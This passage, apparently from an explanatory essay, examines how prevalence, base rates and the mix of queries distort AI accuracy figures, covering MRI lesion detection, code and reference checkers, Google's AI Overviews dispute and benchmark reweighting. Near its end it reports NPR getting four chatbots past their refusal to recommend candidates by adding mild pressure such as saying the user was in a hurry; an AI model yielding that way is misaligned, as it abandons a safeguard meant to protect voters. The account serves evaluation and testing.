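A hospital might still use such a model if it could accept the confident answers and defer the others to a clinician. For each model, the researchers tried every confidence threshold and recorded the largest share of patients' slices for which answers could be accepted while keeping errors among those answers within a limit. With a limit of 5 percent, the share was zero for every model. With a limit of 10 percent, it was 24.4 percent for Gemma-4-12B and at most 2.5 percent for every other model. They also tried a cruder rule that ignores confidence and accepts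 every "yes", every "no" or every answer.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Slices kept by confidence, at most 10% errors | Slices kept by confidence, at most 20% errors | Slices kept by the cruder rule, at most 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 70% | 24.4% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 69% | 60% | 0 | 57.8% | 0 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 64% | 57% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
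| MedGemma-4B | 42% | 81% | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |

At the 20 percent limit, Gemma-4-12B and MedGemma-4B kept more slices when the rule ignored their confidence. For Gemma-4-12B, this was because its confidence depended mostly on which answer it gave. Across both groups of people, its confidence averaged 0.969 for correct "yes" answers, 0.970 for wrong ones, and 0.905 for "no" answers whether right or wrong. Qwen3.6-27B gained from a threshold because 20.2 percent of its "yes" answers were wrong, and dropping the less confident ones brought the error rate under the limit.

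The researchers describe the problem with a formula for the covariance between confidence c and correctness z, which is positive when a model tends to be more confident in its right answers:

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + differences within each answer

Here q is the share of "yes" answers, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean confidence of "yes" and "no" answers. If a model is more confident when it answers "yes", the first term is positive among the glioma patients, because "yes" was right more often than "no", and the model's confidence seems to indicate when it is right. The term is negative among the volunteers, because every "yes" was wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness had opposite signs in the two groups for all eight models, and for Gemma-4-12B it was −0.82 among the volunteers.

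The two groups also differed in scanners and image preparation. To isolate the effect of prevalence, the researchers held each model's sensitivity and specificity at their values for the glioma patients and recalculated its errors for sets of slices in which 10 to 90 percent had a lesion. The first row below gives their result for Gemma-4-12B, and the other rows follow from the same sensitivity and specificity.

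| Gemma-4-12B | 70% of slices have a lesion | 10% of slices have a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers that are wrong | 17% | 81% |
| "No" answers that are wrong | 56% | 6% |
| Accuracy | 64% | 69% |

The model's likelihood ratio is 0.616 / 0.298, or about 2, so a "yes" only doubles the odds of a lesion. That is enough to make a "yes" probably right when lesions are common, but when they are rare, most "yes" answers are still wrong. Someone looking only at accuracy would miss this and see a five-point improvement.

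The jump from 17 to 81 percent is a calculation that holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, and the researchers did not observe it in a new group of patients. In a real clinic with fewer lesions, sensitivity and specificity would probably change too, so predictive value formulas adjust only partly for a difference in prevalence, as Usher-Smith and colleagues warn. The MRI data contain hints of this. Gemma-4-12B's specificity was 70 percent on the patients' lesion-free slices and 53 percent on the volunteers' slices, though the skull was visible only in the volunteers' images and may have caused errors. On the smallest lesions, the models' sensitivity ranged from 3 to 46 percent, and their average confidence was barely lower than on large ones.

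Some of the scored errors may come from errors in the reference standard. The outlines were based on several types of scan, and a lesion visible on one type may not show on the single image given to the model. The researchers therefore repeated the test for four models on 620 slices with either a large lesion or no outlined area nearby, and again no threshold met the 5 percent limit. Because they chose thresholds after seeing the results, the zeros are strong evidence of failure, and a figure such as 24.4 percent is the best case for this sample. The largest model had 27 billion parameters, so the error rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026. Prevalence would have the same effect on any model with the same sensitivity and specificity.

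### Yes-or-no verdicts

The same arithmetic applies to an AI system that gives yes-or-no verdicts. When a system checks pieces of code for security flaws, a flaw is the condition, a warning is a positive result, and prevalence is the share of the checked pieces that are flawed. The arithmetic also applies to a system that judges whether claims are false.

*Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a code checker built from several language-model agents on flawed code and on repaired versions of such code. The checker flagged 82 of the 100 flawed samples, a respectable sensitivity, but also 86 of the 102 repaired ones. Its likelihood ratio is 0.82 / 0.84 = 0.97, so on this set a warning barely changes the odds of a flaw. *Recall Without Discrimination* defends the trade-off because a missed flaw may lead to a breach, while a false alarm only wastes an engineer's time. But a program that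 flagged everything would miss none of the flaws. The checker may do better on ordinary code, since a repaired sample can differ from the flawed version by a single line.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested language models that check whether the references in scientific papers are genuine. Its main test set contained 1,119 references, about 54 percent of which were fabricated or garbled. Organisers of a real conference would expect a far smaller share. The table applies Bayes' rule to the published detection and false alarm rates, using 2 percent as the lower prevalence.

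| Checker | Bad references flagged | Good references flagged | Flags that are right, 54% bad | Flags that are right, 2% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 71% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 61% | 3% |

An organiser who relied on GPT-5.1 would have to look up about 25 references to find one bad one. Prevalence can also reverse a comparison between models. GPT-5.1 is slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test set (72 percent against 69), but if only 2 percent of references were bad, Gemini would be right about 94 percent of the time and GPT-5.1 about 59 percent. Gemini would still miss half of the bad ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate decides whether a checker is usable, because a person has to review every flag. They reduced that rate to about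 4 percent, and found 99 percent of bad references, by running a rule-based program before the language model. They developed the program alongside the test set, so they treat this result as an upper bound.

Users can sometimes observe predictive value directly without knowing sensitivity. In May 2026, Anthropic reported on a project in which its model Mythos Preview searched open-source software for security flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and 90.6 percent were valid. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so its sensitivity is unknown. Predictive value was lower for curl, a data-transfer program. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team judged one to be real, one to be an ordinary bug and three to be false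 alarms.

Low prevalence is a plausible reason, since the curl project had already published 188 vulnerabilities and the easier ones were probably gone. Five findings are too few to confirm this, and the definition of the condition may matter as much as its prevalence. In a later batch of 45 AI-generated reports, Stenberg counted five vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. The predictive value is 11 percent if only vulnerabilities count and 91 percent if any genuine bug does. The security company VulnCheck has questioned a later version of Anthropic's figure, 91.4 percent, partly because the public list of findings contained more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. That is weak evidence of false alarms, since a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else reported first.

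### Confidence signals and free-form writing

When a system indicates how confident it is in an answer, that indication acts as the test, and the condition is that the answer is correct. Prevalence is then the system's accuracy on those questions. The same indicated confidence should therefore be trusted less on a hard set of questions than on an easy one.

Researchers can also treat a wrong answer as the condition and look for a signal that detects it. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) does this for models solving school mathematics problems, where the prevalence of errors was about 5 or 6 percent. At that prevalence, only about a third of the answers flagged by a signal with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity would be wrong. Errors are hard to flag in a reliable model, as a rare disease is hard to screen for, because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings.

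A detector's percentage score may not be a predictive value, because the chance that an essay came from AI also depends on how many students use AI. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses a teacher who reads the score as that chance. In the paper's example, the detector has 95 percent sensitivity and specificity and one essay in a hundred comes from AI, so only about 16 percent of flagged essays are AI-written. If half the essays came from AI, 95 percent of the flags would be right. A developer who calibrates the score on an evenly split collection, so that nine in ten essays scored 90 percent are AI-written, builds the 50 percent prevalence into it. When only one essay in a hundred comes from AI, the same score would mean about an 8 percent chance that the essay is AI-written.

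Free-form writing does not fit into a two-by-two table. In a summary of a report, a reader cannot count the true negatives, because there is no definite number of false statements that the chatbot correctly left out. A fact-checker can split the summary into claims and judge each one, but the resulting table measures how well the fact-checker separates true claims from false ones. It also misses any important point that the chatbot never mentioned. Only the lessons about the mix of requests and the kinds of error carry over from medicine to free-form writing.

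### Where the analogy stops

Prevalence depends on the question and the setting, so each use of a general-purpose system has its own prevalence, and most of these are unknown. A developer could measure how often a model wrongly calls a contract clause unenforceable, but only the user's law firm could find out how many of its own clauses are unenforceable.

People may disagree about what counts as the condition being tested for. Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of reference checkers changed depending on whether a real paper cited with the wrong venue counted as a fabrication, and conferences have not agreed on whether it does. Some medical diagnoses are disputed too, but people agree on what a test for a virus should detect.

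AI services also change without notice. Kim and colleagues treat their results for hosted models as dated snapshots because a company can change a model without changing its name. People can also rewrite their text until it gets past a detector, a problem that cancer screening doesn't have.

The odds formula also assumes that, given the true answer, the system's mistakes are unrelated to whatever shaped the user's opinion. Otherwise, multiplying prior odds by a published likelihood ratio gives the wrong result, and AI advice often fails this condition. A doctor and a model looking at the same blurred scan may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies. Asking the same model twice provides an even weaker second opinion. Medical tests can share errors too, but a blood test usually adds information that the doctor could not see.

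### How people weigh AI advice

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Experts are prone to it too. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* found it to varying degrees in many surgeons' answers to written cases. One case involved a suspected fracture of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, with a prior probability of 5 percent. A positive CT scan with 85 percent sensitivity and 75 percent specificity raises the probability of a fracture to only about 15 percent.

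In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied how people respond to a result from an AI. They showed 377 people in the United States 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Participants then saw an AI assistant's verdict, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their estimate. The assistant was right 76 percent of the time. It correctly classified 82.5 percent of the people over 21 and 70 percent of those under 21, so an "over" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 0.825 / 0.300 = 2.75.

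Participants left their estimate unchanged in 79 percent of cases. But when they put the chance of "over 21" at 10 percent or less and the AI disagreed, their average estimate rose from 2.5 to 31.8 percent. Under Bayes' rule, it would have risen to about 7 percent. When they started just below 50 percent, they moved by about 8 points, although the correct change under Bayes' rule was more than 20. They therefore gave the AI too much weight when they were nearly certain and too little when they were unsure.

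The researchers also fitted a version of Bayes' rule to all 60,252 pairs of estimates:

log(final odds) = 0.78 · log(initial odds) + 0.51 · log(likelihood ratio) + 0.14

If people used the rule perfectly, both weights would be 1 and the constant would be 0. The weight of 0.78 on the initial odds suggests base-rate neglect, and the weight of 0.51 means people discounted the AI's advice even more. Kovach and colleagues note that Agarwal and others had found radiologists discounting AI in a similar way. The equation fits less well than two other models because it cannot produce the large jumps people made when the AI contradicted a firm opinion.

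Those jumps may have been sensible. Participants were right only 62 percent of the time before they saw the advice, so many of their near-certain estimates needed correcting. They also based their initial estimates on their impression of a photograph, without being told that half the people were over 21. The experiment is better evidence about how people combine AI advice with their own opinion than about how they use prevalence.

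The study tested one remedy by telling about half the participants the AI's overall accuracy and showing them its rates of correct verdicts for each age group beside every recommendation. Their estimates changed in much the same way as the other participants' did. Publishing sensitivity and specificity is evidently not enough to make people calculate with them.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, dealt with prevalence directly. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most prevalent human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases. Participants made a choice, saw the advice of an AI tool and could then change their mind. Each person used two tools. One had learned from equal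 numbers of cases of each disease, and the other from data in which dengue was heavily over-represented. The researchers selected the cases so that both tools were right exactly half the time.

Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers interpreted this as little neglect of the base rate, because participants chose dengue less often. But that seems like a great deal of neglect for a disease with six local cases on a continent. Advice from the balanced tool cut the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 21 percent, while advice from the skewed tool raised them by 58 percent. Participants using the skewed tool also became more inclined to choose dengue as the session went on, even before seeing its advice on a new patient.

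The skewed tool also did harm that an accuracy figure would not have revealed. When participants were wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the tool's answer 55 percent of the time on average with the balanced tool, but only 12 percent of the time with the skewed one. Many had apparently noticed that the skewed tool suggested dengue too often, and they disregarded its suggestions even when it was right. The sample was small, and few people would keep using a real tool that was wrong half the time. But because both tools had the same accuracy on the cases shown, the difference in behavior must have come from the kinds of errors the tools made.

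## Which queries was the figure measured on?

Four 2026 studies of AI chatbots and AI search reported headline error or conflict rates of 9 to 86 percent. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, found wrong answers in about 9 percent of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) found errors in 13.9 percent of chatbots' answers about how to vote. *Artificial Authority* (2026), by Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, reported a 57 percent error rate on financial questions. Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, found factual conflicts on 86 percent of shopping questions.

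| Figure | Who ran the study | Questions | What counted as an error | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Oumi, for the New York Times | 4,326 short factual questions from a benchmark | A wrong answer to the question asked | AI Overviews |
| 13.9% | Dewey Square Group, for IFPG | Voters' questions about voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate information | Answers from seven products |
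| 57% | Saturn | 121 questions about personal finance | Any required figure, rule, warning or deadline missing or wrong | Answers from 17 models |
| 86% | Product.ai | 220 shopping questions | A repeatable contradiction over a checkable detail | Questions, across eight services |

### Voting, money and shopping

The voting study used real voters' questions. In 5.9 percent of answers, the chatbot made an error serious enough to mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline or election date, while the other errors were less serious. McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and the details here come from Bot Mutiny's summary of her report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). IFPG has no chatbot to sell, though Dewey Square is a political consulting firm whose clients care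 what chatbots tell voters.

The average of 13.9 percent describes none of the seven products well. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If every product got the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7 percent. Anthropic objected that IFPG had tested Claude partly through an interface for programmers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's answers through that interface with those on the website and found them similar.

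The choice of topic also affected the figure. *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, gives IFPG's error rate across all voter questions as 5.1 percent. If that is correct, the rate for voting logistics alone was nearly three times as high.

Forum AI, another company that tests chatbots, published much higher figures in May. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, and that 90 percent of the same answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. In The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, who once ran news partnerships at Meta, hopes the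 results will push developers to take news as seriously as mathematics and coding.

Saturn sells a specialised alternative to general chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in their failings. It asked 18 models its 121 questions, five times each, and excluded one retired model from the headline figure. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, explains that an answer passed only if it contained everything on Saturn's list of requirements. More than half of the failures were omissions. In 18.4 percent of failures the model left out a figure, limit or deadline, and in 37.1 percent the answer was incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of failures, or about 3.5 percent of all answers. A customer mainly worried about invented tax rules would therefore learn little from the 57 percent failure rate.

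The models passed 54 percent of the time on Saturn's easiest questions, which required no calculation, and 12 percent on the hardest, which combined several tax rules. Their overall pass rate of 43 percent depends on how many questions of each kind Saturn included, and Randall does not report how Saturn chose them. The British consumer group Which? tested 15 common money questions chosen from search trends, and scored each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria. Which? would deduct some points from an answer that left out one deadline, while Saturn would fail it.

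Product.ai also profits from doubts about chatbots. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that Product.ai put each question five times to the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, collecting 8,794 answers. The 86 percent is the share of questions that had a conflict, though some journalists took it for a share of the answers. Cawley (2026), in *Study*, wrote that the models were "wrong 86% of the time" while quoting a definition of conflict that includes disagreements between services over product specifications. If seven services list the right weight for a laptop and the eighth repeatedly lists a wrong one, the question has a conflict even though most of the answers are right.

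With eight services, a modest error rate can produce a very high conflict rate. If each service independently has a 22 percent chance of repeatedly getting some detail wrong on a given question, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.78⁸, or 86 percent. Real services probably share some mistakes, so 22 percent is only an illustration, but Product.ai's own price check also suggests a modest error rate. Of the 913 price answers it could verify, 85 percent matched the current price. The wrong ones were off by a median of $300. The size of these errors matters to a shopper, but neither the conflict rate nor the share of matching prices shows it.

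The four headline figures are not evidence that chatbots handle voting better than money and are worst at shopping, because the studies differ in their questions, products, grading rules and what they counted. The grading rule alone can change a figure substantially. Oumi also checked whether the pages linked from each Overview supported every claim in it, and only 39 percent of Overviews were both correct and fully supported. The other 61 percent failed this stricter test, a higher failure rate than in Saturn's study.

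### The dispute over Google's AI Overviews

The New York Times commissioned Oumi's study after coming across HallOumi, the company's tool for detecting unsupported claims. The Times published the results in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* In its account of the study, Oumi advertises HallOumi and its platform for building similar tools.

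The questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer that doesn't change over time. Oumi's program typed each question into Google and took a screenshot of the Overview, retrying several times if none appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 then checked whether the Overview contained the right answer. In October 2025, when Overviews ran on Google's Gemini 2 model, 85 percent were correct. By February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3, 91 percent were. Over the same months, Overviews became harder to check, because the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37 to 56 percent.

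Google told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). It complained that SimpleQA is full of errors, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the questions do not reflect what people search for.

Oumi responded to the first complaint by saying that Google prefers its own version of the benchmark, SimpleQA Verified, which keeps about a quarter of the questions and has fact-checked answers. Gemini models score within about three percentage points on the two versions. Three points is a small difference for a model with 70 percent accuracy, but it would be a third of a 9 percent error rate. On the second complaint, Oumi says it checked a small sample of the AI verdicts by hand and allowed for the graders' mistakes in its estimates.

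Oumi's reply does not address the third complaint, because the questions in SimpleQA Verified come from SimpleQA and are no more like ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the complaint was "somewhat valid", but he considered outside evaluations crucial because companies have a conflict of interest when they test their own systems.

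Even if Google is right about this, the true error rate could be higher or lower than 9 percent. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model got wrong, which makes SimpleQA harder than a random set of factual questions. But OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without internet access, and a question that is hard to answer from memory may be easy to look up. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28 percent of the time, about three times the rate Oumi found for Overviews, which can draw on search results.

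SimpleQA also leaves out some kinds of questions that may be harder for a search engine. The New York Times describes a data analyst who saw a headline about the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when Hogan had died. The Overview, displayed directly above an article about the death, stated that there were no credible reports of it. SimpleQA cannot test for this kind of error because it only includes questions whose answers don't change over time. It also doesn't cover disputed questions or requests for advice about a worrying symptom.

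Two of Oumi's own choices also affect the figure. It graded only the answer to the question asked, so an Overview that gave the right date counted as correct even if the next sentence was false. It also kept only Overviews whose links all led to specific passages its program could find, and these may differ from the ones it left out.

Google could resolve much of the disagreement, because it knows what people search for. The computer scientist David Bader told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data.

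### Millions of wrong answers an hour

The New York Times article also said that Google gives "tens of millions of erroneous answers every hour". Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 571 million an hour, and 9 percent of that is 51 million. Other outlets gave different totals. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions both millions of inaccurate answers a day and tens of millions an hour, while TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* gives 600 million a day, or 25 million an hour.

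A sound estimate needs three numbers:

wrong answers per hour = searches per hour × share of searches that show an Overview × error rate of those Overviews

The 51 million figure assumes that every search produces an Overview, which Ortiz notes is untrue. It also assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. The table shows the result, in millions of wrong answers an hour, under other assumed values, all chosen for illustration.

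| Share of searches with an Overview | 9% wrong | 3% wrong | 1% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 50% | 26 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 10 | 3.4 | 1.1 |

"Millions an hour" holds in every cell, even if Overviews are nine times as reliable on real searches as on SimpleQA. "Tens of millions" requires either a high error rate or Overviews on nearly every search. Both totals count every display of a wrong answer, including those nobody reads. Neither total measures whether Overviews leave people worse informed, because, as The Decoder notes, the study did not compare them with ordinary search results, which can also be wrong.

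The share of searches with an Overview also varies by topic and date. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that around February 2, 2026, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links, apparently more often for election queries than for other queries. If Google withholds summaries where mistakes are likely, the error rate of the remaining summaries falls even if the model has not improved. Oumi ran its second round of tests in February 2026 as well.

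### How the choice of questions shifts a score

Keeping only the questions that one model failed can greatly raise another model's error rate. Suppose writers draft 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and an older model answers 95 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones correctly. If the writers keep only the questions it got wrong, they have 40 easy and 120 hard ones, so the share of hard questions rises from 20 to 75 percent. A newer model that gets 99 percent of easy questions and 80 percent of hard ones right would score 95.2 percent on the full draft but 84.8 percent on the final benchmark, so its error rate roughly triples, from 4.8 to 15.2 percent.

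This calculation assumes that the surviving questions are no harder for the newer model than others of their kind. If the two models tend to fail on the same kinds of questions, the newer one will score even lower. Filtering a benchmark this way therefore disadvantages models that resemble the older one. OpenAI screened SimpleQA's questions with its own GPT models, which may have given Google's models a slight advantage.

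Benchmark writers have a good reason to prefer hard questions, because a benchmark on which every leading model scores 99 percent cannot show which is best. But questions that separate models well may be a poor guide to how often any of those models will be right in ordinary use.

*Radiology's Last Exam* (Datta et al., 2025) tested radiologists and AI models on 50 deliberately difficult imaging cases. Fully qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 percent of them correctly, trainees 45 percent and the best AI model of the time 30 percent. The trainees' score shows how hard the cases are. Taking 30 percent as the model's accuracy on a hospital's daily scans would be spectrum bias, because many of those scans are normal or show common conditions.

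Testing on textbook cases inflates a score. An exam question usually describes typical symptoms, includes the facts needed for the diagnosis and leaves out most irrelevant details. A patient typing into a chatbot may omit the decisive symptom or paste in three pages of laboratory results. Case-control studies of medical tests overstate the tests' accuracy for a similar reason.

Health benchmarks contain few raw medical records. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues at Apple, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer questions from six public benchmarks. Only 0.6 percent contained text copied directly from a medical record. Questions that combined several types of medical data came almost entirely from online forums, where patients had already put their findings into words.

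### Health benchmarks and visits to the doctor

The Apple researchers also compared the purposes of the benchmark questions with the reasons Americans visit a doctor's office.

| Purpose | Share of benchmark questions | Share of US doctor visits |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic condition | 5.5% | 39% |
| Preventive care | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Diabetes, high blood pressure and obesity together accounted for less than 3 percent of the questions. Suicidal thoughts appeared in 73 questions, of which 62 came from a single collection of forum posts. Only nine came from the benchmarks that the researchers grouped as conversational or based on data from wearable devices. A chatbot could therefore get a high average score on these benchmarks even though they barely test how it would respond to a suicidal user in a live conversation.

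OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sorted the questions into categories. Two physicians reviewed a sample of 80 and found 97 percent of its labels reasonable, so misclassification is unlikely to explain the gap between 5.5 and 39 percent. The comparison with doctor visits is a bigger weakness, because people see doctors for prescriptions and examinations that a chatbot cannot provide, and they may ask a chatbot things they would never make an appointment for. Rajkomar and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or managing a condition. In the benchmarks, symptom checking and chronic care together make up about 30 percent of questions. The categories may not match exactly, but by this comparison the benchmarks do not seem short of such questions overall.

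Some of the other gaps may be smaller than they look. Only 4.6 percent of the questions came from or concerned people over 65, but the researchers could identify age only from clues in the text. A 70-year-old who asked about back pain without mentioning her age would probably count as an ordinary adult. The six benchmarks also differ greatly, so a developer's score on one of them reflects that benchmark's mix of questions, not the pooled mix.

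Rajkomar and colleagues argue that the benchmarks contain too few questions on the neglected topics to tell whether models perform worse on them. With enough questions on each topic, an evaluator could reweight the results to fit a different mix of topics.

The choice of inputs matters just as much in red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) lists "distributional validity" among the conditions for drawing conclusions about real use from a test, meaning that the test inputs must represent those the model receives in actual use. For a security test, the relevant users may be determined attackers, who are a small minority. Hostile prompts can be suitable for that test but useless for estimating how often an ordinary user will see a harmful answer.

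### What people ask chatbots

AI companies have the best records of what people ask, and some have published summaries. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Harvard University classified a sample of more than a million conversations. Nearly 80 percent were about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and about 4 percent of messages concerned computer programming. The same year, Anthropic matched millions of Claude conversations to occupational tasks and found that more than a third involved computing and mathematical work. The two companies used different categories, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. A benchmark weighted to match ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 would have been a poor guide to how reliable Claude was for its users.

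Researchers outside these companies can use public chat logs. One of the largest, WildChat, contains about a million conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to ChatGPT. Those volunteers may ask different things from paying customers, and they have reason to leave out anything private, such as medical records.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported factual error rates on prompts chosen to represent real ChatGPT conversations. About 5 percent of responses from the version that reasons before answering contained a major factual error, compared with 22 percent for OpenAI's earlier o3 model. This kind of test addresses Google's complaint about SimpleQA. However, outsiders cannot check whether the prompts were representative, and an average over all ChatGPT traffic may not hold for the questions a lawyer or a nurse asks.

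Representative prompts are also a poor way to study rare but important requests. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, NPR posed as three kinds of New York voter and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. After two or three prompts, in which NPR said, for example, that the user was "in a hurry", four produced lists of candidates for at least some of the voters. OpenAI objected that the experiment was "not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". Anthropic reported that about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude during one week in September included requests for voting recommendations. Both companies may be right about typical use, but NPR was testing whether the chatbots would keep refusing under mild pressure. A representative sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about one request for voting recommendations, far too few to measure how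 often refusals fail.

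## Can a score be converted to another mix of queries?

A user who knows their own mix of queries can sometimes calculate a model's accuracy on it from published results. Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each kind of query, weighted by each kind's share of the benchmark, so the user keeps the published accuracies and replaces the benchmark's shares with their own.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for an example. On BoolQ, GPT-4o answered 91 percent of questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 90 percent. On RACE-H, a set of high school reading comprehension questions, GPT-4o scored 55 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84 percent. The table shows each model's overall accuracy, calculated for three mixes of the two question sets.

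| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 50% | 73% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The models are nearly equal for someone whose questions mostly resemble BoolQ, and 26 points apart for someone whose questions mostly resemble RACE-H. GPT-4o's 55 percent looks doubtful, though, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82 percent on the same questions. It also conflicts with the paper's estimate that all four models it tested would succeed on at least 80 percent of a combined set of coding and reading tasks, since the published scores would put GPT-4o at about 68 percent. The figures are therefore poor evidence about GPT-4o, although they still illustrate the arithmetic.

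### Importance weighting

The general form of this calculation is importance weighting. Each graded question gets a weight

r = share of such questions in the user's mix / share of such questions in the benchmark

and the estimate of the user's accuracy is Σ r·y / Σ r, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the 93.3 percent in the earlier three-kind example came from a benchmark of 700 easy, 200 middling and 100 hard questions. For the second group of users, half of whose queries were hard, each easy question counts 0.29 times, each middling one 1.5 times and each hard one 5 times. The weighted score is the same 76.8 percent as before, but the 95 percent margin of error grows from 1.4 points either way to 5.0, because half of the result now rests on 100 questions.

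Weights can be estimated even when nobody has sorted the questions into kinds. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, predicted AI models' scores on a new programming benchmark from their results on older ones. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers representing its content, then trained one statistical model on the old prompts and another on the new. An old prompt's weight is the ratio of the probabilities these two statistical models assign it. The researchers capped the weights so that a few old prompts couldn't dominate the result, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. Across nine benchmarks, the average error in predicting code correctness was 1.1 percentage points. All four AI models tested were versions of CodeLlama, a family from 2023, so the result may not hold for current models.

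### What reweighting requires

Users can reweight a score to match their own mix of queries only if the developer publishes results for each kind of query or for every question. Many combinations of accuracy on easy, medium and hard queries could produce an overall score of 93.3 percent, and they would give different scores for the user's mix.

A score can be converted to a user's mix of queries only if the benchmark includes every kind of query in that mix. If a kind is missing, calculating its weight means dividing by zero, and reweighting the other questions cannot supply the missing result. Having very few questions of a kind is nearly as bad. If a model handled eight of nine conversations about suicidal thoughts well, its true success rate on such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to almost 100 percent.

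The hardest requirement to meet is that accuracy within each kind of query must be the same in the benchmark and in use. This often fails because of the spectrum effect, in which a label such as "diabetes patient" or "tax question" covers a range of cases and the average within it depends on which cases turn up. The glucose test was more sensitive in the hospital clinic than in the general practice for this reason, and in the brain MRI study Gemma-4-12B's specificity differed between patients' and volunteers' slices. On Saturn's financial questions, the models' pass rate was 54 percent on the easiest and 12 percent on the hardest. If "personal finance" were a single kind, its pass rate would be 46 percent with four-fifths easiest and one-fifth hardest questions, and 20 percent with the proportions reversed. A user who gave "personal finance" the right weight would still get the wrong total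 if the benchmark's mix of easy and hard questions differed from their own.

Dividing queries into narrower kinds helps, since there is less room for variation within "income tax questions that combine two rules" than within "tax questions". But it also requires more graded answers. If a model is right about 80 percent of the time, measuring its accuracy on one kind to within 5 points takes about 250 graded answers. Twenty kinds would take about 5,000, and in medicine or law an expert may have to grade each one.

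### Estimating accuracy from few labels

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, propose a method called LACE that reduces this cost. Experts grade a small random sample of answers. Computers collect cheap signals about every answer, such as a score from another language model, a comparison with a rival's answer, or the model's own stated confidence. For each kind of query, the estimate is

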